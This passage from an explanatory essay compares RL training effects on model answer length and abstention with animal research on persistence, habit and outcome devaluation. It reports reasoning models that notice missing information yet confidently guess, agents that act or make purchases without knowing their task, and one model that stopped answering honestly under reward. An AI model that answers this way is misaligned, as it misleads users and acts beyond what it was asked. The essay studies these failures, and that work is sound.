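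In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same data with the same rewards, changing only the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into updates. The model's answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with a related method called GSPO. GSPO discards some updates for whole responses, and in practice it discards more failures than successes. Successes therefore have more influence on the remaining updates, and the averaging favours short ones. Adding harder maths problems to the GSPO training made the answers grow, so the choice of problems mattered too.

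*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained on right answers alone, and attributes the difference to how training divides the advantage among tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a similar account of GRPO. In e3, Setlur and colleagues also found that ignoring failures kept answers short. Averaging within each response cannot explain their result, because they used a version of GRPO that averages over all the tokens in a group together, so a token in a long failure counted as much as a token in a short one.

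The training in e3 averaged over all tokens in a group, which may itself affect response length. When Wu, Chen and colleagues switched to this kind of averaging, their model's answers on AIME 2024 grew from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens and its accuracy fell slightly. They attribute this to the greater total influence the averaging gives long responses. Both versions of the training in e3 used it, so it is unlikely to account for the whole difference between them.

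### What happens when length costs reward

Developers can discourage long answers by subtracting a penalty for length from the reward, but then giving up quickly may bring a higher reward than continuing, as in the earlier calculation. Li, Lou and colleagues found that such penalties, at every size they tried, made models quickly shorten their answers and solve fewer problems.

They therefore multiplied the reward by a number that falls with length:

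reward = *R* / (1 + *α* × *ℓ* / *m*),

where *R* is the original reward, *ℓ* is the length of the response, *m* is the average length in its group and *α* sets the strength of the effect. With their value of 0.33 for *α*, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75, one half as long earns 0.86 and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so a model cannot gain anything by giving up quickly.

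With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH500 shrank from 3,994 tokens to 1,764, and its accuracy rose from 92.1% to 94.0%. More than half of its earlier work on these easier problems had therefore been unnecessary. On AIME 2024, its answers shrank from 13,213 tokens to 7,923, and its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, higher than after standard training.

Some length penalties that apply only to correct answers work less well. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes one that reduces the reward for a correct answer based on its length relative to other correct answers to the same question. Li, Lou and colleagues tried a penalty of this type on a smaller model. Its accuracy on MATH500 was 76.0% at a low setting and 60.5% at a higher one, compared with 87.2% after standard training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 hardly changed. The model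 had learned to do too little work on the easier problems, where short answers were often right.

Wu, Chen and colleagues used a more selective method. When all 32 attempts at a question succeeded, they cut off the excess from any that were more than three standard deviations longer than average. An attempt that lost its final answer counted as a failure. If one attempt out of 32 fails, the average reward is 0.97, so the failure has an advantage of about −0.97 and each success only +0.03. This may explain why cutting fewer than 0.5% of responses had a noticeable effect. Answers on AIME 2024 averaged 5,151 tokens with the cuts and 6,879 without them, with almost the same accuracy. A training limit of 8,000 tokens probably accounts for much of the drop from the original average of 15,498.

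The shorter answers also carried over to another subject. After the full training, which used only maths problems, the model's answers on a programming test shrank from 13,706 to 6,903 tokens and its accuracy rose from 16.4% to 22.6%. Rewarding Eisenberger's rats and children for easy work had no such effect, but in models, short answers seem to carry over to other tasks at least as readily as long effort does. But because accuracy also rose, the model had probably become more efficient rather than less persistent.

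Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, rewarded a model for correct answers and for matching a target length. The length reward was highest at the target and fell for shorter or longer answers. During training, the target gradually fell from 256 tokens to 87. The model's average answer to grade-school maths problems shortened from 258 tokens to 89, and its accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.2%.

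Another copy of the model, trained with a target of 87 tokens from the start, wrote answers of about the same length but was right only 82.7% of the time. Early practice with longer answers had therefore made the first model more accurate, but it did not keep writing longer answers. Eisenberger's rats continued to prefer the hard press, but pressing hard still earned them more food, whereas the model lost reward whenever it kept to its old length.

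## Do trained models stop when a task cannot be done?

Trained models often don't stop when a task cannot be done. When a question lacks information needed to answer it, reasoning models frequently make something up and answer anyway. They do this more than similar models without the extra training in reasoning. But very little training can change this behaviour, which makes it doubtful that a deep-seated drive to continue causes it.

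### Unanswerable questions and extinction

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks a model how much of a drug to give. The vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the owner doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model cannot calculate the right dose without it, just as pecking cannot produce grain once the tray is disconnected. The model should therefore abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by asking for the weight.

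However, Skinner's pigeon could only learn that the grain had stopped by pecking and getting nothing. While a model answers a question, no error message appears and no reward fails to arrive, so nothing could discourage it. Unlike the pigeon, though, it can detect from the question that a number is missing before it starts work.

A model can also answer such a question without persisting. For example, it can assume the dog weighs ten kilograms and finish in one line. How much a model writes is therefore a better sign of persistence than whether it answers.

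### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Kirichenko's team compiled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked necessary information, while others rested on a false premise, asked about matters of opinion or had no known answer. A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

The team then compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science questions, which reasoning training concentrates on. Giving s1.1 more tokens to reason with made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell.

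The 24% figure is weak evidence about outcome reward because it comes from only two pairs of models, and both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' reasoning, with no reward of their own. The Tülu 3 family of models gives more direct evidence because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell during the stage that used outcome reward. But on questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage of pure imitation, perhaps because the examples included few such questions.

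*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares six pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned version that had learned to follow requests without the extra reasoning training. The researchers warned every model that information might be missing. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true of the instruction-tuned models. Four of the six pairs showed this pattern. The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning training, although the two versions of a model may also differ in other ways.

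They also gave similar questions to people and analysed results from 83 of them. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably more. They usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going. Some of what followed may have been sensible checking, but much of it looks like perseveration, since the evidence already favoured stopping.

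### Training that never pays for declining

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, explains the problem without reference to effort. If training never rewards a model for declining, it selects against declining, as in the earlier calculation with the reward for stopping set to zero. A model learns nothing from impossible questions under such a reward, so it must lose the habit of abstaining on questions it can sometimes answer, and the loss must then spread to those it can't. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues that found this kind of spread when reinforcement learning on school maths, with no tools involved, made a model more likely to call tools it didn't have.

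Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the account more directly by comparing four models before and after outcome-reward training on maths problems. All four became less likely to decline to answer. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable maths problems before training and 8% afterwards, even though every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

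They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The same model now declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable maths problems. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after standard training, although all of its training was in maths. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but abstained about 90% of the time when 30% were.

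These results fit the simpler account well. The spread to factual questions is harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues tested for needless refusals only in maths. A model that refused almost every factual question would also score 99%. In maths, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became somewhat less accurate, falling from 90% to 85% on school problems.

Learned industriousness requires reward to follow hard work. If the simpler account is right, a model rewarded for one-line answers should lose the habit of saying "I don't know" as readily as one rewarded for long reasoning. None of these studies compared the two, but the simpler account explains their results without assuming that the reward must follow hard work.

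Ravikumar argues that the way developers test models adds to the pressure to guess. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. GPT-4o is more accurate, but if a wrong answer loses a point and a right answer gains one, it scores −22.6 and Claude 3 Haiku scores −14.5. A developer who chooses between models on accuracy alone will tend to choose the one that guesses. Ravikumar accepts the objection that companies have made their models more honest without changing these tests, but conjectures that such training works mainly where a model already detects its own uncertainty.

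### Does reward for short reasoning teach a model to stop?

Eisenberger predicted that rewarding easy work would make high effort less attractive. If the same is true of models, rewarding short reasoning should make them give up sooner on impossible questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models abstained better after training that rewarded shorter reasoning, which is consistent with this prediction.

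They trained four reasoning models, three with about 4 billion weights and one with 8 billion, on a mixture of roughly 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Their reward, called SURE, was

reward = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*.

Here *a* is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence mentions any, the last term is zero.

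Suppose a model writes in its fifth sentence that a price is missing. It receives a reward of 1 if it abstains immediately, 0.625 if it writes 15 more sentences and then abstains, and 0.125 if it writes 15 more sentences and then guesses. The reward therefore discourages only work done after the model has identified the gap. A model that solves an answerable problem without mentioning any gap receives 1 however long it takes, so this scheme is quite different from rewarding a rat for easy work.

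With SURE, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with two other rewards. One depended only on *a*, and the other also subtracted a small penalty for each token beyond a minimum length.

| Training | Subjective or false-premise questions declined | Other unanswerable questions declined | Tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions |
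|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 69% | 1,261 |
| Accuracy only | 73% | 85% | 1,170 |
| Accuracy with length penalty | 73% | 84% | 243 |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 591 |

The percentages are for the three smaller models on questions from AbstentionBench, and the token counts are averages for all four models. The accuracy-only reward increased abstention more than SURE did but barely shortened the reasoning. Adding the length penalty cut the reasoning by about four-fifths but did not increase abstention further. With the penalty, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 9 points, compared with 2 points under the accuracy-only reward.

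All three rewards gave credit for justified abstention, which probably explains the difference. The length penalty may also have helped in some cases. On school maths problems with a piece of information removed, Qwen3-4B abstained 87% of the time after training with the length penalty and 73% after training with the accuracy reward alone. But the other three models showed no clear benefit from the penalty, and in three of the four models SURE produced the least abstention of the three rewards.

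The models trained with SURE still increased their effort when prompted to. When a prompt told the smaller ones that the task was very important and needed detailed reasoning, they wrote 354 more tokens on unanswerable questions, compared with 293 more before training. With the length penalty, the increase was only 103 tokens. If SURE had produced a general aversion to effort, we would expect a smaller increase.

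The parallel with Eisenberger therefore seems mostly a similarity in wording, and even his own experiments gave little support to his prediction about easy work. A fair test would be to reward models only for short answers to solvable problems, never for abstaining, and then see whether they gave up sooner on unsolvable ones.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

According to the discrimination account of partial reinforcement, an animal keeps responding because it can't yet tell that rewards have stopped. Models, however, can often detect that a question is unanswerable, but they answer it anyway.

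Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often models recognise that information is missing but answer anyway. They used a language model to check whether each piece of reasoning indicated that information was missing, then compared the result with the final answer.

| Model and training | Noticed missing information | Abstained |
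|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, no further training | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| The same, with reward for abstaining | 64.7% | 52.7% |
| The same, trained to judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, no further training | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| The same, with reward for abstaining | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| The same, trained to judge first | 72.9% | 72.4% |

Before further training, both models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had noticed the problem. Rewarding justified abstention greatly narrowed the gap between noticing the problem and abstaining. Prompting the models to first check for missing information worked about as well, with abstention rates of 52.7% and 65.8%.

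To close the rest of the gap, the researchers trained the models to begin by writing down whether the question was answerable. If a model wrote that it was not, it had to stop reasoning and abstain. Qwen3 detected missing information only slightly more often than with the simpler reward, but when it did, it now almost always abstained. DeepSeek's average response to unanswerable questions shrank from 2,606 tokens to 349. The models were also sometimes too cautious, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 4 to 5 points.

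A model's internal activity can also contain information that its answers don't reflect. Before training one of their models on the logic task described earlier, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity. After the model had stopped giving honest answers, the classifier could still distinguish true conclusions from false ones, so the reward had changed the answers without erasing the information needed to answer honestly.

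A model that detects a gap in a question and fills it with a guess behaves as we would expect if training had rewarded answers and never rewarded stopping. The model may also treat the guess as helpful, since people often fill small gaps in a question themselves. Guessing would be reasonable if the model stated its assumption clearly, but much less so if it gave a definite answer without mentioning the assumption.

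### Ten updates on one problem

If a model can already spot when information is missing, a small change might be enough to make it act on that. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tried to make that change with a single problem. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but the rate for the first 16 minutes is missing.

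The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy has fixed weights and is instructed to answer the question if it is answerable and abstain otherwise. The second copy is given only the question and writes 32 attempts. At each token in these attempts, training moves the second copy's probabilities closer to those of the instructed copy. After ten such updates, the researchers tested the second copy without the instruction. The training used no rewards, correct answers or labels marking the question as unanswerable.

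| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Original model with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| Same method, 1,120 varied problems | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Ten updates on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |

The effect extended beyond arithmetic to questions about history and graduate-level science. Qwen3-8B improved by a similar amount, from 47.8% to 85.9%. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, improved only from 53.5% to 64.1%, though it had done better earlier in training.

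The result depended on the missing information. When the researchers put the opening rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that version, the model declined 45.8% of unanswerable questions, about the same as before. Short prompts with missing information but no numbers or mathematical terms raised abstention to 76.7% on average. But the two unanswerable problems on which the instructed and uninstructed copies differed least produced almost no change.

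Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that something was missing in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but still answered 42.7% of those. That share fell to 15.2% after two updates and 4.5% after ten. A classifier fitted to the original model's internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training. Given one question of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 96% of the time. The updates seem to have changed what the model did when something was missing, but not its ability to detect this.

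### How deep is the disposition to answer?

Two sentences of instruction removed more than half of Qwen3-4B's unsupported answers, and ten updates removed about three-quarters. A deep-seated disposition to continue should be harder to remove, so this tendency looks more like a default that applies until something indicates that stopping is acceptable. Eisenberger's students also changed how hard they worked depending on which experimenter gave them the task.

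Training on one payphone problem changed behaviour in history and science, so the tendency to answer probably depends on something that many subjects share. This supports the idea of trained tenacity as a general disposition, at least for answering questions. The ease of the reversal doesn't count against that idea, which concerns only how widely a tendency applies. It also doesn't show how the tendency arose, because outcome reward could have built it over thousands of updates even if ten are enough to override it.

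Li and Gu's method copies what a model already does when instructed, so it can't help a model that ignores the instruction. The largest model they trained had 8 billion weights, and the test questions required a single answer instead of hours of work with tools. An agent that has spent a day on a task may behave differently from a model that has just read a short question. A useful further test would be to resume ordinary outcome-reward training after the ten updates and measure how quickly the old behaviour returns.

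Learning to stop on impossible questions need not make a model give up on hard ones. Gu and colleagues trained two models with the simple reward for abstaining, then tested them on 450 difficult but solvable maths problems, with eight attempts at each. Qwen3 solved 86.9% of them, up from 86.4% before the training, and DeepSeek solved 77.8%, up from 76.7%. These gains are too small to mean much, but neither score fell. Qwen3's average response shrank from about 44,000 tokens to 35,000, and unproductive hesitation fell by 40%. If a single disposition to keep going controlled persistence on both impossible and hard problems, weakening it should have made the models solve fewer of the hard ones.

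## How can an experiment tell a persistent habit from pursuit of a goal?

An experiment can make an outcome worthless to an animal without directly changing the behaviour that used to produce it, and then measure whether the behaviour continues. Rats that have pressed a lever for food for only a short time press less once they have learned to dislike the food. After long training, they often press as much as before, which suggests a habit. No published experiment appears to have tested a language-model agent in quite this way. In the closest one, agents often kept working on a task after researchers replaced its description with meaningless letters.

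### Tolman's definition of purpose

In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), the American psychologist Edward Tolman defined purpose by observable behaviour, without mentioning consciousness. Purposive behaviour persists until the animal reaches a particular end, and it is teachable, meaning that the animal changes its route when it learns a better one. A review of the book noted that experiments could find both features even in a paramecium, a single-celled organism.

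*Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* describes a similar distinction that the American psychologist William James made in 1890. Iron filings drawn toward a magnet stick to a card placed in the way, whereas Romeo climbs the wall between him and Juliet. By this standard, an agent that tries eleven ways around an obstacle looks as if it is pursuing a goal.

Tolman's student D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a maze to reach food, then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. After a single run, the rats did as well as before, so they had clearly learned more than a fixed series of swimming movements. But the experiment doesn't rule out every kind of habit, because a habit of turning left at a particular corner would also survive the change to wading.

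### How habits can imitate purpose

In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, Hull (1937) tried to derive purposive behaviour from links between stimuli and responses. In his simplest case, an animal has two habits in the same situation, a strong one that fails and a weaker one that would succeed. Each failure weakens the strong habit, and some of that weakening spreads to the other habit.

Suppose the wrong habit starts with a strength of 1.0 and the right one with 0.6. The animal follows whichever is stronger, and does nothing if both are below 0.2. If each failure takes 0.1 from the wrong habit and 0.03 from the right one, the animal makes the same mistake six times. The strengths are then 0.40 and 0.42, so it switches, and success strengthens the right habit. If each failure takes 0.06 from the right habit instead, the animal makes the mistake nine times and gives up without trying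 the right action.

This mechanism can lead an animal to perseverate, change its method or give up, although nothing in it represents the outcome. An observer who saw only the behaviour could easily conclude that the animal was trying to reach a goal.

Hull needed a further mechanism to explain how an animal gets around obstacles to reach the same end. He proposed that a small part of the response to food, perhaps a slight chewing movement, begins while the rat is still running towards it. The sensation of this movement then prompts actions that have led to food before, so the rat tries another route when one is blocked. Hull called this anticipatory response the physical basis of purpose. It is arguably a represented goal, because it is an internal state that corresponds to the food and helps produce the behaviour. If so, Hull explained how habit learning could create a goal, but did not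 show that animals lack goals.

### Making the food unpleasant

To tell a habit from pursuit of a goal, researchers have to change how much the animal wants the food. Extinction, in which the food stops coming, doesn't do this, because an animal like Skinner's pigeon presumably still wants it.

The standard method is outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used in experiments published in 1981. Nelson (2006) describes its three steps in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*.

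1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. At another time, when it cannot press the lever, the rat gets some pellets and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After this has happened a few times, it avoids the pellets. Control rats also get injections, but the researchers do not pair the pellets with sickness.
3. The rat can press the lever again, but no pellets come. The researchers compare its presses with those of the control rats.

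A rat that presses to get a pellet should press less than the control rats from the start of the test, because it no longer wants one, while a rat that presses because it is in the box with the lever should press as much as they do. Both the test group and the control group eventually slow down because pressing brings no food, so only the difference between them matters.

The third step has to take place without food. If pressing still produced pellets, each unpleasant pellet would punish the press before it, and even a pure habit would weaken. Researchers therefore bring the pellets back only in a later test, to check that the rats have learned to dislike them.

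Adams and Dickinson's rats earned 50 pellets at one press each, then 50 more on a schedule that rewarded an average of one press in nine. After learning to dislike the pellets, they pressed less than the control rats. Their pressing was therefore goal-directed, even though half of their rewards had come on a partial schedule. But in an experiment Adams published in 1980, rats kept pressing for pellets they had learned to dislike. Those rats had trained for five days, mostly on a schedule in which a reward became available about once a minute.

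Researchers can also make food less attractive without causing sickness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. They drank that flavour for 45 minutes before one test and a different flavour before another. Mice with little training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. Each mouse took both tests and had a full meal before each, so hunger alone does not explain the difference.

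### The effect of longer training

In 1982, Adams tested whether practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. The table shows the results of three of his experiments, with approximate numbers of presses calculated from the schedules.

| Training | Pellets earned | Presses | Did rats press less once they disliked the pellets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for every press | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Reward for every press | 500 | 500 | No |
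| Mostly one press in nine, over 2 days | 100 | 500 | Yes |
| Mostly one press in nine, over 10 days | 100 | 500 | No |
| Mostly one press in ten | 100 | 550 | Yes |
| Mostly one press in ten | 500 | 4,550 | No |
| Mostly one press in ten, with extra free pellets | 100 | 550 | No |

The number of presses can't fully explain why pressing became habitual. The first two rows fit the common belief that repetition creates habits, but the rats in the third row pressed as often as those in the second and remained goal-directed. Spreading the same training over more days was enough to make pressing habitual. The rats in the last row got many of their pellets for free, with the lever out of reach, and their pressing became habitual too. Nelson concludes that habit depends partly on how much of the reward an animal has received, whether earned or free.

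Dickinson and three colleagues found a similar effect of training in 1998 with a different test. Rats learned to press two levers for food, and then pressing one of them began to delay the delivery of a sugar solution. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to press the delaying lever less than the other, but rats that had earned 360 on each did not. These rats got less sugar because they kept pressing, and an agent with a strong habit of continuing could similarly miss a reward for stopping.

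Long training doesn't always produce a habit. In experiments by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla, rats that had learned several actions for different rewards still responded to devaluation after extended practice. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019), a review of research on animals and people, notes many failures to produce habits through long training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five such failures in people, including attempts to repeat an earlier study that had succeeded with people who pressed keys for snacks over three days. The evidence that practice creates habits is therefore much stronger for rats with a single lever than for people.

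A habit may also hide a goal-directed action without replacing it. Nelson describes an experiment in which rats with long training became sensitive to the value of the food again when researchers temporarily shut down a small region at the front of the brain. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can also restore goal-directed control. So an animal that fails the test may still have learned what its action produces.

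### Reward schedules and habit

In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared ratio schedules, which give a reward after some number of responses, with interval schedules, which reward the first response after some amount of time. After the same number of rewards, rats on ratio schedules pressed the lever less when the food was devalued, while rats on interval schedules did not. Matching the groups for how often presses earned food, or for the time between rewards, didn't remove the difference.

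Dickinson argued that an action becomes habitual when an animal no longer notices that changes in its behaviour change its rewards. Suppose a rat doubles its rate from 10 to 20 presses a minute. If one press in ten earns a pellet, it gets 120 pellets an hour instead of 60. On an interval schedule, where a pellet becomes available about a minute after the last one, a rat pressing at random moments gets about 57 instead of 55, so it has little chance to learn that pressing faster brings more food. After long training, a rat's pressing may also become so steady that it rarely experiences what happens when it presses more or less.

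Outcome reward in AI training is more like a ratio schedule than an interval schedule, because success usually depends on what the model does rather than on how much time has passed. If Dickinson's explanation applied to models, this training might favour goal-directed control. But the comparison is loose, because a model doesn't experience changes in its rewards from one attempt to the next.

Bouton's experiments are more relevant to the partial-reinforcement effect. His group trained rats to press a lever only during a 30-second tone. Devaluation still made these rats press less after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas rats that can press throughout a session may form a habit after about 360. The rats earned food during only half of the tones, because the schedule often made them wait longer than 30 seconds. The researchers then compared this schedule with one that let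 rats earn food during every tone, keeping the total number of rewarded presses the same.

The rats rewarded during every tone formed a habit, while those rewarded during half of the tones remained goal-directed. Experiments with a six-second tone gave the same result. Bouton suggests that animals keep paying attention to an action when its reward is uncertain and stop when it is fully predictable. However, when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the box, rats formed a habit with either schedule.

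These results suggest that persistence produced by occasional reward need not be habitual. With at least some signals, partial reward can keep an animal sensitive to the food's value. An agent that succeeded only some of the time in training could likewise be both very persistent and goal-directed.

The effect of reward frequency is less clear. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, trained rats on two levers presented alternately, each delivering a different food. A reward became available every 15 seconds on average for one group and every 90 seconds for the other. After 15 sessions, the 15-second group pressed out of habit and the 90-second group was goal-directed. But the 15-second group had also received about 1,400 rewards, compared with 470 for the 90-second group. When the researchers reversed these totals by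 changing session lengths, both groups were goal-directed.

Hu and colleagues also cite an earlier study with a single lever. After moderate training, pressing was goal-directed when rewards were frequent but not when they were rarer. With longer training, pressing for the rarer reward became goal-directed too, which is the opposite of the usual effect of practice. No simple rule about schedules covers all of these results, so we cannot tell whether a behaviour is a habit just from how often it was rewarded.

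### Agents with no task

A language-model agent's instructions usually state the outcome it is meant to achieve, so researchers can change that outcome and leave the rest of the text the same. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, using three simulated settings: ALFWorld (household jobs), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (an online shop).

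One experiment used 400 moments from the middle of real attempts, with every copy of the task description replaced by "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions, the current situation and the available commands. It was instructed to write out its thinking, then either act or ask the user a question. The table shows how often each of five models acted without asking for the task, based on ten responses at each moment.

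| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted much more often when the situation suggested a next step, such as opening a closed safe after picking up a phone and walking to the safe. In ALFWorld, it acted in 99.7% of responses when there was such a step and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 60% and 2%. In WebShop, it nearly always acted in both cases.

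This looks like a habit in the psychologists' sense, an action prompted by the situation. However, removing the task is different from making its outcome worthless. The researchers who made rats sick could check that the rats no longer wanted the pellets, whereas a model that sees "xxxx" can still guess what the user wanted. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus had just selected grey curtains. It noted that the goal was missing, reasoned that it must have chosen grey for a reason, and bought them. The model was still acting toward an outcome it had inferred.

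Some actions, such as opening a container to see what was inside, would also have been reasonable whatever the task was, so a second language model judged which actions depended on the missing details. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged in 920 of its 960 actions that the requirements were missing, and the judge found that all 920 depended on those requirements. This is similar to how the reasoning models identified missing information in a question and still answered it.

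Liu and colleagues also gave agents incomplete or contradictory instructions for whole attempts. The agents could ask for clarification, and a useful question would get them the full instructions. They asked nothing in 82% of attempts. In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 84% of the time with full instructions and 52% with faulty ones. It failed 62 attempts with faulty instructions that it had completed with full ones, and it asked no questions in 59 of them.

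### Agents with a new task

A second experiment is closer to devaluation because it made the old action wrong. Liu and colleagues kept the situation the same but gave the agent a new task that called for a different next step. For instance, if the recorded agent chose a blue product, the new task might ask for a red one. The researchers built 458 such cases, checked that each new task was possible, and measured how often models still took the old action. They call this source-action persistence, although it is closer to perseveration.

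Seven models were first trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded responses and receives no reward. After 800 updates, the old action had become more common in 20 of 21 combinations of model and setting. In ALFWorld, it rose from 0.6% to 14.3% of responses for Qwen3-8B and from 6% to 55% for Ministral-8B.

The researchers tested reinforcement learning in a separate, much smaller experiment. They trained only Qwen3-4B, using GRPO for 200 updates. The table compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning of the same model.

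| How often Qwen3-4B took the old action | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% |

Imitation also produced this kind of insensitivity, so reward isn't necessary for it. Reinforcement learning caused a smaller increase than imitation in two settings and a much larger one in WebShop. Because these results come from one model and two very different training programs, we can't say which method generally has the stronger effect.

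Another problem is that the measure counts a response with no readable command as a change of action, so a model that learns to write valid commands can appear to become more insensitive. This probably doesn't explain most of the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because the old action also became more common between the 20th and the 800th update in all but one case. This explanation is harder to rule out for reinforcement learning, which penalized badly formatted responses.

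Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn to rely on the situation because, in training, the situation alone is often enough to predict the next action. If every recorded agent holding a phone beside an open safe puts the phone in the safe, a model can copy this action without reading the task. Training also reduced the models' average attention to each word of the task and increased their attention to the current situation. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but the change fits this explanation.

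The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples that began by restating the task, but the old action still became more common during training. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Stating a goal in written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the goal controls what an agent does next.

A different kind of training helped somewhat. During reinforcement learning, the researchers copied some unsuccessful responses, paired them with a similar task, and made them less likely there too. Qwen3-4B then took the old action in 8.6% of responses in ALFWorld, 1.1% in ScienceWorld and 28.4% in WebShop. It also completed more tasks of kinds it had not seen in training, with a gain of 12.7 percentage points in ALFWorld. Insensitivity to the task therefore results at least partly from how developers train a model.

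### Testing persistence after failure

Neither experiment measured tenacity. The agents were in the middle of ordinary attempts, and the researchers did not test how long they kept trying after repeated failures. The results show that an agent's next action can depend more on the situation than on the stated task. They don't show that the agent lacks goals. An agent that wanted to finish whatever job it seemed to be doing, or to complete a purchase, would also have carried on.

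A closer equivalent of the devaluation test would start with agents that have already failed several times to repair a program, for example. One group would read a message saying that the user has deleted the project and has no use for the repair. The other would read a message of the same length about something unrelated. Neither message would tell the agents to stop. The researchers would then count how many more times each group attempted the repair. At the end, they would ask the agents whether the user still needed the program, much as researchers check that rats have learned to dislike the pellets.

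If both groups understood the message but kept trying equally long, their persistence would look like a habit. If the first group stopped sooner, its persistence would depend on the value of the repair. That would be evidence of a goal within one task, like a rat's goal of getting a pellet, but not of a unified goal. To test for a unified goal, researchers would have to devalue one outcome and see whether persistence fell across many tasks that could lead to it. Even then, goal realists and goal reductionists could disagree about whether the agent had a distinct internal goal or many learned patterns that responded to the same information.

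## Can the two theories replace a unified goal?

The two theories can partly replace a unified goal as an explanation of persistence. They can explain why an agent keeps trying at many unrelated tasks when it seeks no outcome common to them all. They explain much less about how it gets around an unfamiliar obstacle. They also cannot show that a persistent agent lacks a unified goal, because training can reward an agent equally whether or not it has such a goal.

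### The case for goal reductionism

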